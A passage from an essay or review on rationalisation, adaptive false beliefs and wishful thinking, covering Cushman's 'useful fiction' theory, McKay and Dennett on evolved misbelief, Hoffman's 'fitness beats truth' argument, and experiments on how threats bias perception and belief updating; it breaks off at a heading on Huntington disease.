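Even if dissonance causes rationalisation, it doesn't explain why people's minds work this way. Cushman compares this explanation to saying that people eat because they are hungry, which is true but doesn't explain why hunger evolved. A mind that changed its beliefs to suit its mistakes would seem worse off. Someone who wants a biscuit from the kitchen but absent-mindedly walks into the living room gains nothing by deciding that the biscuits are in there.

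Cushman begins by claiming that much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or custom, rather than from reasoning or error. An infant draws back from a steep drop by instinct. Someone entering a dark room turns on the light out of habit. In Fiji, pregnant and nursing women avoid certain kinds of seafood because custom forbids them. None of these people needs to work out what would happen if they did otherwise.

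Cushman next argues that such behaviour contains information about the world. Natural selection favoured infants who kept away from edges, flipping the light switch usually worked, and communities kept customs that served them well. Most of the seafood that the Fijian custom forbids is toxic, and especially dangerous to fetuses and infants. The custom therefore protects a woman who follows it, even if she doesn't know about the toxins.

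She can learn that fact by treating her own behaviour as if she had reasoned her way to it. Cushman describes this as an approximation of Bayes' rule:

probability of certain beliefs and desires, given the action ∝ probability of the action, given those beliefs and desires × their prior probability

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior probability excludes explanations that fit the action but are otherwise implausible. Someone who jumps back from a snake could explain her reaction by supposing that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows, but she already knows that animals can't use crossbows.

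Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a certain fish harms babies, and she notices that she never eats it. If she had reasoned about it, she would have avoided a harmful fish 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one 15 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90/15 = 6, so her odds become 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent.

Finally, her later reasoning improves. The custom only forbids her to eat the fish while she is pregnant or nursing. Once she believes the fish is poisonous, she can also decide not to feed it to her baby or a sick relative. Beliefs are more flexible than habits. A parent acting out of habit may turn on the light in a room where a baby is asleep, but a parent who thinks about what the switch does will leave it off.

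Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction". The fiction is that the woman avoided the fish because she believed it was poisonous, but it is useful because the fish really is poisonous. Other psychologists, following Daryl Bem, had suggested that people watch their own behaviour to discover what they already think. In Cushman's theory, the person may not have had the thought beforehand, and creates it.

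The fiction's usefulness depends on how the behaviour arose. The woman used a likelihood ratio of 6 because a person who reasoned would avoid a harmful fish six times as often as a harmless one. But she was following a custom, so she needs to know how much more often customs forbid harmful fish than harmless ones. If that ratio is also close to 6, she learns something true. If customs forbid both equally often, the ratio is 1 and she should have stayed at 20 per cent.

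The worker who stays for the pay would have stayed whether or not the solvent was safe, so she would be too confident if she took her decision as evidence of its safety. Cushman's theory gives her more support for believing the solvent is safe if she handles it without gloves because everyone at the plant does, and the workers would have given up that custom if people had fallen ill. Even then, the custom may only show that the solvent doesn't cause harm quickly.

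### Objections and replies

Several of the published commentaries argue that rationalising often produces false beliefs. Jason D'Cruz describes a scientist who ignores her colleagues' criticism and explains this by deciding that they can't understand such original work. If she believes it, she may persist with a failing project until it ruins her career. Jake Quilty-Dunn cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to think that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews, though eating beef is no evidence about cows' emotions. Quilty-Dunn thinks such beliefs keep people motivated by protecting their good opinion of themselves.

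Cushman replies by separating two kinds of rationalisation. Self-serving rationalisation makes the person look good and generally makes her reasoning worse, while self-benefitting rationalisation extracts information and generally improves it. Both may use the same mental process. Cushman accepts that the first kind is real and well documented, and says that the original article was meant to add the second. This answers the charge that the theory ignores self-deception, but it gives the worker no way to tell which kind she is using, because believing that the solvent is harmless would feel the same to her either way.

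Ellis and Schwitzgebel point out that rationalisation can harm other people. Someone who gives her real reason for a belief can change her mind when a friend shows that the reason is bad. But if the worker cites the leaflet as her reason for thinking the solvent is safe, and her friend shows that it is out of date, she may cite the older workers' good health instead. Her friend can keep refuting her reasons without reaching the real one, which is that she needs the job.

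Rationalisation can also protect a bad habit. Stephen Weinberg and Jonathan Weinberg imagine someone who, without realising it, copies his older colleagues in saving little for retirement. The colleagues have a generous pension plan that the company no longer offers to new staff. If he knew he was copying them, he might notice the difference. Instead he finds some other reason for saving little, which hides the mistake. The Weinbergs think this is most likely with decisions that people make rarely and get little feedback on. Deciding whether to spend years working around a slow-acting chemical is an example.

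Cushman concedes that instincts, customs and habits go out of date faster than they used to, and that what was good for survival may not be morally right, but argues that abandoning custom altogether would be worse. A child who ignored every recipe and worked out how to bake from her own knowledge would make terrible bread. This is a good reason to respect custom in general, but it doesn't show which customs are worth keeping, and people who have just rationalised a custom are poorly placed to question it.

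Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka raise a more technical problem, that people may count the same habit as evidence more than once. Someone who walks her dog by the road and not the river may conclude that she is afraid of the river. The next day she takes the road again out of the same habit, and treats this as a little more reason to fear the river. Similarly, if the woman in Fiji counted each day's avoidance as new evidence, though she was only following the same custom, her odds that the fish was harmful would rise from 1.5 to 9 to 54 by the third day, a probability of 98 per cent. To avoid this, she would have to remember that she had already drawn the lesson from the custom.

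Other critics doubt that people rationalise often enough for it to matter. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that the change in the holiday experiment was tiny. They also note that most of the Fijian mothers told interviewers the forbidden seafood was risky, so they were not following custom blindly. Cushman could answer that the mothers got this belief by rationalising the custom, but the interviews can't show whether they held the belief before they began following it.

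Cushman argues that the small effects are to be expected. Experimenters trick people into arbitrary choices so that nothing else can explain a change of mind, but a sensible person learns little from an arbitrary choice. Someone who feels strongly drawn to Greece while looking through brochures can learn more by asking herself why. This is a fair point about the experiments, though it means they offer little support for the useful kind of rationalisation.

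Wim De Neys offers some evidence for this from a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though many people say 10. De Neys reports that people who reason well often give the right answer at once but need time to think before they can give a correct reason for it. They can check their answer by adding up the prices, while the worker has no similar way to check her belief about the solvent.

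## Whether natural selection favours true beliefs

Cushman's infants keep away from steep drops because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Many philosophers and biologists think selection favoured true beliefs for the same reason. A woman who knows where the water is and which berries are poisonous will usually leave more surviving children than one who is wrong about both. If people inherit the abilities they use to form beliefs, abilities that produce true beliefs should become more common. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, call this the default presumption. They accept that there are exceptions. A man who is right about when his flight leaves may catch it and die in a crash, but selection depends on what usually happens, and such accidents are rare.

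Selection favours whatever spreads a person's genes, so true beliefs have an advantage only where they help spread those genes. Genes also spread through relatives. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so a tendency to help a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. A false belief can also benefit someone other than the believer. McKay and Dennett mention parents who teach a child that martyrs go to heaven. If the child's death raises the family's standing, the parents may end up with more descendants even though the child gains nothing.

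Beliefs can also be wrong but good enough for practical purposes. Casati and Bertamini (2010), in *False beliefs and naive beliefs*, point out that people make systematic mistakes about pendulums, mirrors and shadows. Waitresses may misjudge the surface of the water in a tilted glass more than housewives do, perhaps because their work trains them to attend to the glass. Other beliefs, such as opinions about quantum theory, have no clear effect on how many children people have, so selection would not remove the false ones. Selection would also do little to correct a mistake about a solvent that makes people ill only after their children have grown up.

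### Fleeing from predators that are not there

Even where a belief matters for survival, one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. Suppose a woman gathering food hears a rustle in the bushes. Running away from nothing costs her 1 unit, ignoring a real predator costs her 99, and either correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of a predator is p, running costs (1 − p) × 1 on average and staying costs p × 99. She should run whenever

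99p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + 99) = 1%

If predators cause 2 rustles in every 100, she loses 98 units by running every time and 198 by staying every time. She should therefore always run, even though there will be no predator 98 times out of 100.

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss call this idea error management theory and use it to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. They argue that, for men in the evolutionary past, missing a chance to have a child was a worse mistake than courting someone who was not interested.

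The woman in the bushes doesn't need a false belief, because she can think there is probably no predator and run anyway. McKay and Dennett make the same point about people who look before crossing a road when they are almost sure nothing is coming. If they had to bet their lives one way or the other, they would bet that no car was coming. Similarly, a worker who always wears gloves may think the solvent is probably safe.

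Haselton and Buss reply that selection may have produced false beliefs even if a cautious policy would have worked. A man who wrongly believes that a woman is interested in him has more reason to approach her and less fear of rejection, and his confidence may win her over. They think researchers have to determine separately for each bias whether it involves a false belief.

The theory can predict either hope or fear, depending on which mistake does more harm, so researchers need to estimate the harm from each beforehand, as with Lieder and Griffiths's method. Wearing gloves needlessly does the worker much less harm than getting ill from the solvent, so the theory predicts excessive worry, even though the worker would rather believe the solvent is safe.

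### Remembering "danger" instead of a probability

To run at exactly the right times, the woman must remember how likely a predator is and how bad each mistake would be, then combine the two. A mind with little memory might store only one word for each place, "danger" or "safe". *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) treats an organism's fitness as depending on both its errors and the resources it uses to process information, so a cruder memory could be an advantage. In a commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, Konrad Talmont-Kaminski similarly argues that rules of thumb fast and simple enough for people to use will also produce some systematic false beliefs.

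On this account, the woman remembers a thicket as "danger" if the chance of a predator there is above 1 per cent. She then simply believes a predator is there. She is usually wrong, but the belief makes her run when she should.

Remembering only "danger" serves her less well when she faces a different decision. Suppose she can walk through the thicket or take a detour and lose 10. If the chance of a predator is 2 per cent, she loses about 2 on average by walking through, so she should walk through. If she remembers only "danger", she takes the detour and ends up about 8 worse off on average. Someone who remembers the probability can make both decisions well, but has to remember more.

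It may be hard to tell whether a woman who treats a thicket as dangerous believes that it is or is only acting on that assumption. Keith Frankish suggests testing this by offering people increasing rewards for accuracy. If she says that the thicket is probably empty once the reward is large enough, she was only acting as if it were dangerous.

### McKay and Dennett's search for useful false beliefs

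McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection has favoured in their own right. They call any false or partly mistaken belief a misbelief. Some misbeliefs arise when the mind malfunctions. One patient with dementia, who had trouble processing faces, took his own reflection for a stranger. Many people have similar trouble without reaching this conclusion, so McKay and Dennett think a second fault kept him from rejecting it. Others arise when the mind is working normally. A skilled liar can fool a healthy person, and a straight stick looks bent in water to someone with perfect eyesight.

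A misbelief that arises normally may still be a by-product of something useful. Some car mirrors make the traffic behind look farther away than it is, because they are shaped to show more of the road. Drivers benefit from the wider view, but not from misjudging the distance. McKay and Dennett therefore set four conditions for an adaptive misbelief:

- It arises when the mind is working normally.
- It is a belief, and not just a cautious way of acting.
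- Misbeliefs of its kind regularly helped people survive and reproduce in the evolutionary past.
- The misbelief itself helped, and not only the system that produced it.

The last condition excludes many errors that come from caution, even sincerely believed ones. A smoke detector that sometimes goes off for no reason is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms do no good, and the best detector would catch every fire without them.

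Delusions also fail as examples of false beliefs that natural selection favours. After a car accident left a musician paralysed, his partner broke off all contact, but he came to believe that the relationship continued. The delusion may have protected him from despair, but McKay and Dennett point out that feeling better does not necessarily lead to more descendants.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly, since someone who believes her own lie won't show signs of lying. But if the lie is about where food is, believing it stops her from going to eat the food. McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for Trivers's theory. In a preliminary study by McKay and colleagues, strangers met briefly and then played a game in which they could cooperate or cheat. When players could double the stakes with one partner, they were less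 likely to choose people who scored high on a test of self-deception.

Placebos, such as sugar pills, can help patients who believe they are taking real medicine. One explanation is that an immune response uses a lot of energy, so the body holds it back until help seems near, and a doctor with a pill is usually a sign of help. If so, selection favoured responding to true signs of safety, and a sham pill triggers the same response, much as saccharin satisfies a taste for sugar.

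McKay and Dennett were less sure about religion. Fear of a god who punishes cheats might keep people from cheating, and so from being caught by their neighbours. In experiments by Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan (2007), people who had just unscrambled sentences containing words such as "God" gave more money to a stranger. But words such as "civic" and "jury" had a similar effect, so belief in a watchful god may not have been the cause.

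Norenzayan, Shariff and Will Gervais reply that in the study with adults from outside the university, the religious words affected believers but not atheists. They add that the gods of most small societies neither know everything nor care much about morality. If early human societies were similar, belief in a watchful, moral god probably spread through culture rather than genes. McKay and Dennett later accepted that religious beliefs might be a cultural kind of evolved misbelief.

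### Positive illusions

Only positive illusions met all of McKay and Dennett's conditions. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's control over events and one's future. McKay and Dennett extend the idea to beliefs about loved ones. In one study, 95 per cent of people rated their partner above the average partner in intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. In another, 86 per cent of parents thought their children had more good qualities than the average child, and these parents were more satisfied with parenthood. Such beliefs could help keep couples together and encourage them to look after their children.

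These beliefs are useful whether or not they are true. For example, a father who thinks his daughter is exceptionally clever may take better care of her. McKay and Dennett expect selection to favour a tendency to believe such things without good grounds, which produces a false belief when the daughter is ordinary.

Their main evidence about health comes from a study by Reed and colleagues (1994) of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, when there was little effective treatment. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than men who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and how healthy the men said they were. But a man may notice that he is getting worse in ways that a questionnaire misses, and his decline would then be causing his acceptance.

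Even if hope lengthens life, it may not spread genes. The philosopher Ruth Millikan cites Richard Dawkins's example of the runt of a litter. Once the care it receives would do its siblings more than twice as much good as it does the runt, the runt's genes would spread better if it died. Millikan suggests something similar may often have been true of dying adults whose relatives were looking after them. She also asks why people would need false beliefs to motivate them when selection could simply have made them more motivated.

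Other critics doubt that positive illusions are as common as they seem. In a survey of 828,516 American high-school students in the 1970s, 70 per cent rated themselves above average in leadership and only 2 per cent below. But Cokely and Feltz point out in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief* that most people can be better than average at some things. If one of ten drivers has ten accidents and the other nine have none, the average is one accident, and nine of the ten drivers are safer than average.

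Justin Kruger, Steven Chan and Neal Roese report that people also underestimate themselves. People tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, and worse at hard ones, such as programming. Students think they are more likely than the average student to live past 70 but less likely to live past 100, though living past 100 is at least as desirable. People may be thinking mainly about their own chances and forgetting that others find the same things easy or hard. If so, limited reasoning would explain these beliefs without wishful thinking.

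There is also evidence that positive illusions do harm. David Dunning describes patients who ignore their doctor's orders because they wrongly think they can manage their own blood pressure. Teenage girls who thought they knew a lot about birth control were more likely to become pregnant within a year, regardless of how much they actually knew. An unwanted pregnancy may be bad for a girl, but selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, so this overconfidence might even have spread in the past. Researchers therefore can't judge whether selection favoured an illusion by whether it makes people healthier or happier.

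Carol Dweck notes that positive illusions are much weaker or absent in East Asian cultures that value self-criticism, though other researchers have found them there. She thinks selection more likely favoured a readiness to adopt the beliefs of the people around us. Gary Marcus suggests that positive illusions are a by-product of confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, which also affect beliefs that aren't about oneself. If Marcus is right, positive illusions fail the test that McKay and Dennett used to reject other misbeliefs.

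Optimism seems to help some people in some circumstances, but these studies don't show that selection favoured false optimism. McKay and Dennett themselves think true beliefs usually help people survive, and they treat positive illusions as an exception.

### "Fitness beats truth"

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and colleagues go much further, arguing that selection favours perceptions that guide useful action, and that these need not resemble the world at all. Their main argument is the "fitness beats truth" theorem, which Prakash, Hoffman and others published in 2021.

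*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) describes a model in which two kinds of animal compete in a series of encounters. A truth-first animal uses its senses to work out the most probable state of the world and acts on it. A fitness-first animal uses the same information only to choose the action with the best expected payoff. In the model, fitness-first animals always drive truth-first animals to extinction. *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) adds that the fitness-first strategy assumes a fixed link between the world and what the animal senses, and a fixed payoff for each state of the world.

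Suppose an animal must choose between two territories, each of which could be in one of two states.

| Territory | Food in the likelier state (60%) | Food in the other state (40%) | Average food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |

The truth-first animal assumes each territory is in its more likely state, so it chooses red, expecting 5 units of food instead of 4. The fitness-first animal chooses blue and does more than twice as well on average.

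But a third animal could remember both states and their probabilities, work out the average payoffs and also choose blue. It would know more about the world than the truth-first animal and do just as well as the fitness-first one. In this example, the truth-first animal loses because it ignores the less likely state, not because it is too accurate. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the theorem is circular, because it amounts to the claim that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. The paper also objects that the theorem gives no guidance on which features of the world an animal should detect.

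Hoffman's argument is stronger when perceiving more detail takes more resources. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with four equally likely states. Suppose these are large red, small red, large blue and small blue berries, and the red ones are poisonous. An animal that sees only colour has one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities, and always knows which berries to eat. Another animal can tell the two small kinds apart but confuses the large ones. It has 1.5 bits on average, but makes the right choice only 75 per cent of the time. An animal's success therefore depends on which differences it can see, not just how many.

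If the colour-only animal's goal changes and it needs to pick out large berries, it can do no better than chance, while an animal that sees both colour and size succeeds at both tasks. Suppose a correct choice scores 1 point and each bit of information the animal takes in subtracts 0.1. When only colour matters, the colour-only animal averages 0.9 and the animal that sees both averages 0.8. When colour matters half the time and size the other half, the colour-only animal averages 0.65 and the other still averages 0.8.

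Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also show that if extra detail requires no extra resources, adding it never lowers the best result an animal can achieve. They cite Berke and colleagues (2022), who studied animals that must use one representation of the world for many unrelated tasks. People are an extreme case. Knowing where a river is can help someone drink, fish, wash, avoid drowning and find the way home, and nobody can know which of these will matter next.

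This reply works best for space and movement. *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024) argues that the results of an animal's actions depend on geometry and physics, so its model of them can't depart far from reality. The reply works less well for a belief that people use for only one purpose. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes a simulation in which agents came to misperceive the payoffs of cooperating and so cooperated more. An agent that suddenly saw the payoffs accurately could have exploited its neighbours, at least for a while.

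Even if Hoffman is right about perception, the theorem doesn't support the idea that selection favours comforting beliefs. An animal that puts fitness first chooses the territory where it will do best rather than the one it wishes were good. A worker whose mind worked this way would avoid the solvent if it threatened her chances of raising her children.

### Evolutionary causes and personal motives

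Explaining why a tendency spread doesn't tell us what the people who have it want. A father who overrates his daughter does so out of love, not to spread his genes, and he would love an adopted daughter in the same way. If McKay and Dennett are right, parents who thought too well of their children left more descendants, but no parent had to know or care about this.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that survival and reproduction are usually too distant to guide a particular choice, so animals evolved to pursue rewards that tended to go with them, such as food, warmth and sex. People can now get many of these rewards without the original benefit, for example by having sex without having children. Ainslie thinks imagination makes this even easier, because a person can enjoy a hopeful belief whether or not it helps her survive.

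The worker may want to believe the solvent is safe because she loves her children, dreads illness and needs her wage. Natural selection may help explain why people love their children and fear illness, but that doesn't make her belief an adaptation. People did not evolve around industrial solvents, and a clear liquid that causes harm over twenty years may not trigger the fears that kept her ancestors away from snakes and rotten food.

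What spreads a person's genes isn't necessarily good for that person. A child who dies a martyr may have helped spread the family's genes but lost everything. Conversely, a woman who decides not to have children may have accurate beliefs and a happy life, though selection would not favour her decision. Jeffrey Schloss and Michael Murray argue that at our best we look for the truth, while selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and we can't assume that what selection favours will always lead us to the truth. A worker who wants to know whether a solvent is safe therefore still needs evidence about the solvent.

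## Beliefs about danger to one's own life and health

A person in danger has a reason to find out what threatens her so she can stay safe, but wanting to feel safe also gives her a reason to believe that nothing does. Error management theory predicts that people will worry too much about a solvent if gloves are cheap and the illness it could cause is terrible, while in Akerlof and Dickens's model they can deny the danger completely. Researchers have found evidence of both responses.

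### Failing to see a threat

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people are worse at recognising something when they have reason to fear it. In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory wore a device on one wrist that could give electric shocks. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt was dangerous, and in others a right tilt was. A shock followed a dangerous tilt one time in three, within eight seconds.

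Participants earned money for correct answers, and their answers had no effect on the shocks, so they did best by reporting what they saw. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking by subtracting participants' accuracy on dangerous patterns from their accuracy on safe ones. Someone who always answered "safe" would score 100 points, and someone who always answered "dangerous" would score minus 100. A habit of answering "left" would not affect the score, because each tilt was dangerous half the time.

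Three online experiments replaced the shocks with the loss of money that participants had received at the start.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Accuracy lost on threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shocks) | 60 | The tilt of one patch | 4.1 points |
| 2 (money) | 221 | The tilt of one patch | 16.5 points |
| 3 (money) | 426 | The general tilt of eight patches in a row | 4.3 points |
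| 4 (money) | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 8.5 points |

On average, the 1,114 participants judged 78.1 per cent of the safe patterns correctly and 69.8 per cent of the threatening ones. Since guessing would give 50 per cent, the threat removed nearly a third of their advantage over guessing. The effect varied too much between tasks for us to predict how large it would be for a real solvent.

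In all four experiments the bias was larger when the pattern was harder to make out. In the first, it was about 8 points for the most difficult tilts and about 2.5 for the others.

The second and fourth experiments included rounds in which nobody could lose money, and an earlier version of the paper by Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022) gives the results. In the second experiment, the threat of losing money made participants more accurate when the truth was welcome and less accurate when it was not. They were right 71 per cent of the time when they could not lose money. When they could, they were right 77 per cent of the time for safe patterns and 60 per cent for threatening ones. Fear can't simply have made them worse at the task, because they would then have done best when nothing threatened them.

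Some participants might also have thought that answering "dangerous" would cause a loss. When the experimenters asked afterwards, 81 per cent knew that their answers had no effect. Their bias averaged 8.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the other participants, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The first experiment can also be used to test whether participants followed Bayes' rule. Half the patterns were dangerous, so a participant who followed the rule should have given "dangerous" an average probability of 50 per cent, however poor her eyesight. The parent who stops reading once she is reassured would pass this test, because she correctly weighs what she has read. Participants gave an average of 48.6 per cent. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that the threat affected how they judged what they had seen as well as what they looked for.

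### Losses and gains

In a fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues described the same payments to 600 people in two ways. Half started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one type of pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the other type appeared. Both groups could expect to have £8 after 32 rounds.

The people facing losses were about 14 points less accurate on the unwelcome pattern. Those hoping for gains showed a bias of about 5 points in the opposite direction, towards the pattern that paid nothing. Some may have been hedging, since the accuracy bonus for correctly answering "no gain" partly makes up for the missed gain. Among people who said they liked taking risks, the reversed bias was small enough to be due to chance, as one would expect if hedging caused it.

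This helps explain why earlier experiments, which mostly offered people the chance to win money, gave such mixed results. It is less clear that anxiety was the cause, because average anxiety was only modestly higher in the loss group (3.3 out of 5) than in the gain group (2.9), and people may think about losses differently for other reasons.

Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the reverse. A person's bias in one half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. Participants who said they usually expect the worst tended to be less biased. Those who reported more anxiety tended to be more biased, which would not be expected if wishful thinking fully relieved anxiety. Both relationships were weak.

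### Paying people to be right

If people weigh comfort against accuracy, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, paying them more for accuracy should make them less biased. Engelmann and colleagues worked out how much less. Let p be the probability that the pattern is dangerous, judging only by what the participant saw, and x the probability she comes to believe. M is the prize for accuracy, D the dread she would feel if she were certain the pattern was dangerous, and λ how hard it is for her to fool herself. She maximises

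½(1 + 2px − x²)M − Dx − λ(p − x)²

The first term is her expected winnings, which are highest when x equals p. At the best value of x, the derivative is zero:

(p − x)M − D + 2λ(p − x) = 0

x = p − D/(M + 2λ)

Suppose her dread is as bad as losing 30 cents and λ is 1. With a prize of €1, she lowers the probability she assigns to danger by 0.3/3, or 10 percentage points. With a prize of €20, she lowers it by 0.3/22, or about 1.4 points.

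The participants did not behave this way. Raising the prize from €1 to €20 in the first experiment reduced the bias by about 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Larger bonuses made no clear difference in the second and third experiments either, though they were 80 and 200 times the smaller ones, respectively. Participants had noticed the money, because they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder when the bonus was high, but they didn't become more accurate.

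The formula also implies that the bias should grow in proportion to dread. In the second experiment, participants stood to lose either 10p or £5 at a time. They reported more anxiety about the larger loss (4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.39), but their bias was only about 2.7 points higher, a difference that again could be due to chance.

Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a revised model in which self-deception takes no effort up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, and is impossible beyond it. People in this model do not weigh up how much to deceive themselves, so paying them for accuracy helps only if it leads them to get clearer evidence. They can do little to get a better view of a patch that appears for 150 milliseconds, however much money they could win.

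In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots, enough time to count at least some of them. A larger bonus raised accuracy by about 1.6 points but did not clearly reduce the bias overall, though it did among the 38 per cent who said they sometimes counted. The 9 per cent who said they always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed little bias whatever the bonus, while those who never counted were right 73 per cent of the time.

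This supports the revised model, but participants chose for themselves whether to count dots, and those who did may be more careful in other ways. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had randomly assigned some participants to count. The reduction in bias also appeared in only one of the three groups.

Earlier studies of accuracy bonuses mostly agree with the first three experiments. Simmons and Massey (2012) offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions, and the fans were still too optimistic about their own team. However, Zimmermann (2020) found that money made people's memories less biased in their own favour. Trying harder to remember, like trying harder to count dots, can give a person better evidence.

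If Engelmann and colleagues are right, the weather forecasters Brunnermeier and Parker mention may be accurate because they use good instruments, not because their mistakes have serious consequences. Similarly, a worker's urgent need to know whether a solvent is safe would do little to make her belief more accurate unless it led her to have the air tested.

### Bad news under threat

Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, found that a threat can make people take bad news more seriously. Participants estimated their chances of suffering 40 misfortunes, such as burglary and card fraud. After each estimate, they saw how likely the misfortune was for people of their age in Britain, and they then estimated all 40 again. For a participant who had put her risk of burglary at 40 per cent, an average of 30 counted as good news and an average of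 50 as bad news. In earlier studies with this task, people had changed their estimates more readily after good news than after bad news.

Garrett and colleagues recruited 36 people and analysed the answers of 35. They told 19 of them that after the task they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic, on camera, while a panel judged them. These participants saw the room with the panel's chairs already in place, and had 30 seconds to try six difficult maths problems. The other 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got easy problems. The speech never took place, but expecting it made people more anxious and made their skin conduct electricity better, a sign of sweating under stress.

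The researchers then measured how closely the changes in each person's estimates matched the size of her errors. In the calmer group, the match was closer after good news than after bad. The threatened group showed no clear difference, because it responded to good news about as much as the calmer group did but responded more to bad news. The two groups remembered the figures about equally well.

Because the measure is a correlation, a person who always moves a tenth of the way towards the average scores as high as one who always moves the whole way. It shows how consistently people responded to the news, but not whether they responded enough.

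The speech had nothing to do with burglary or fraud, so the threat appears to have made people more responsive to bad news in general. Garrett and colleagues think this could be useful, because people could stay hopeful in safe places and become more careful in dangerous ones. They also found that the participants whose anxiety rose the most responded the most to bad news, but that analysis used ten explanatory factors for only 27 people, so its results are unreliable.

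The researchers also gave the task to firefighters in Colorado, who did it online while on duty, waiting for calls. Among the 28 who finished, those who felt more anxious favoured good news less, with a correlation of −0.51. This doesn't show that anxiety caused the difference, since anxious people may differ from calm ones in other ways. In one analysis, the more anxious firefighters also responded less to good news, so anxiety may have made them gloomier rather than more accurate.

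### The dispute over the updating task

Some psychologists doubt that this task measures optimism. Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that people who follow Bayes' rule and have no preference for good news can appear to have one. One reason is that the task compares a person's estimate of her own risk with the average risk, and she may have good grounds for thinking that her risk differs from the average.

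Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of burglary is 40 per cent but her own is half that, 20 per cent, because she has a large dog. She then learns that the average is 30 per cent. The researchers count this as bad news because it is higher than her estimate of her own risk. But it is lower than the average she expected, so she sensibly lowers her own estimate to 15 per cent. In the results, she appears to have become more hopeful after bad news.

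A woman who thinks her risk is above average could produce the opposite mistake. But if people more often think they are safer than average, the mistakes will mostly make them look as if they are ignoring bad news. Shah and colleagues showed with computer simulations that unbiased people could produce the usual result, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

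Garrett and Sharot had already dealt with part of this objection in 2014. They asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own, and counted news as good or bad by comparing it with each person's estimate of the average. By this measure, the woman with the dog would have received good news. They still found that people favoured good news. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), they replied to Shah and colleagues with three further tests and reached the same conclusion.

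Burton and colleagues (2022) then tried the task with neutral events, which people have little reason to hope for or fear. Across three experiments with 300 participants, people again seemed to respond more to news in one direction than in the other. The results also changed with the sample and the method of analysis. Hope can't explain a bias about neutral events, so a similar result for burglary is weak evidence that hope is responsible.

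The effect of threat is harder to dismiss, because Garrett and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random. If the task creates a false impression of optimism, it should do so equally in both groups. But the threat also lowered participants' first estimates for the misfortunes about which they later received good news. First estimates determine what counts as good news, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for them. The threatened group had also been more anxious to begin with, and the researchers adjusted for that too. The study had only 35 participants, so the finding needs a larger test, preferably one in which each participant starts from the same known risk.

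### Returning to work during Covid-19

The laboratory studies used small shocks, small losses and a speech. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond studied people who faced a danger to their health in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (2024). In May 2020, they surveyed Americans who were furloughed or working from home because of Covid-19 and would have to return to their workplaces on dates they had not chosen. More than 3,800 people took part (University of Michigan School of Information, *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety*, 2022).

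People due back soon were more optimistic than those with longer to wait. They thought that returning would add less to their risk of infection, and that the illness would be less severe if they caught it. The difference was largest among people aged 60 or over and people with medical conditions that made the virus more dangerous. The researchers found no such differences by gender, education, income, political beliefs or attitude to risk.

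People who were due back at work soon saw less danger in going to work, and more in staying at home, than other people did. A wish to feel better about leaving home would explain both differences. Two other explanations could account for only the first. Employers may reopen first where infections are falling, but that should have made both places seem safer. Workers may also hear about new safety measures as their return date approaches, but a new screen between desks would not make staying at home more dangerous.

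Orhun and colleagues interpret the greater optimism of people in poor health as a sign that people distort their beliefs more when they have more to fear. In the second experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, however, a loss fifty times as large made no clear difference, perhaps because losing £5 is trivial compared with a serious illness. But people in poor health may also have started with higher estimates of their risk, which would leave them more room to become optimistic. Researchers can't settle this with a laboratory experiment because they can't assign people to have heart disease.

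Engelmann and colleagues describe a study by Islam (2021) of people deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the Covid-19 pandemic. People played down the risk to others more than the risk to themselves, perhaps because they wanted to go without feeling selfish rather than because they feared for themselves.

### Huntington disease

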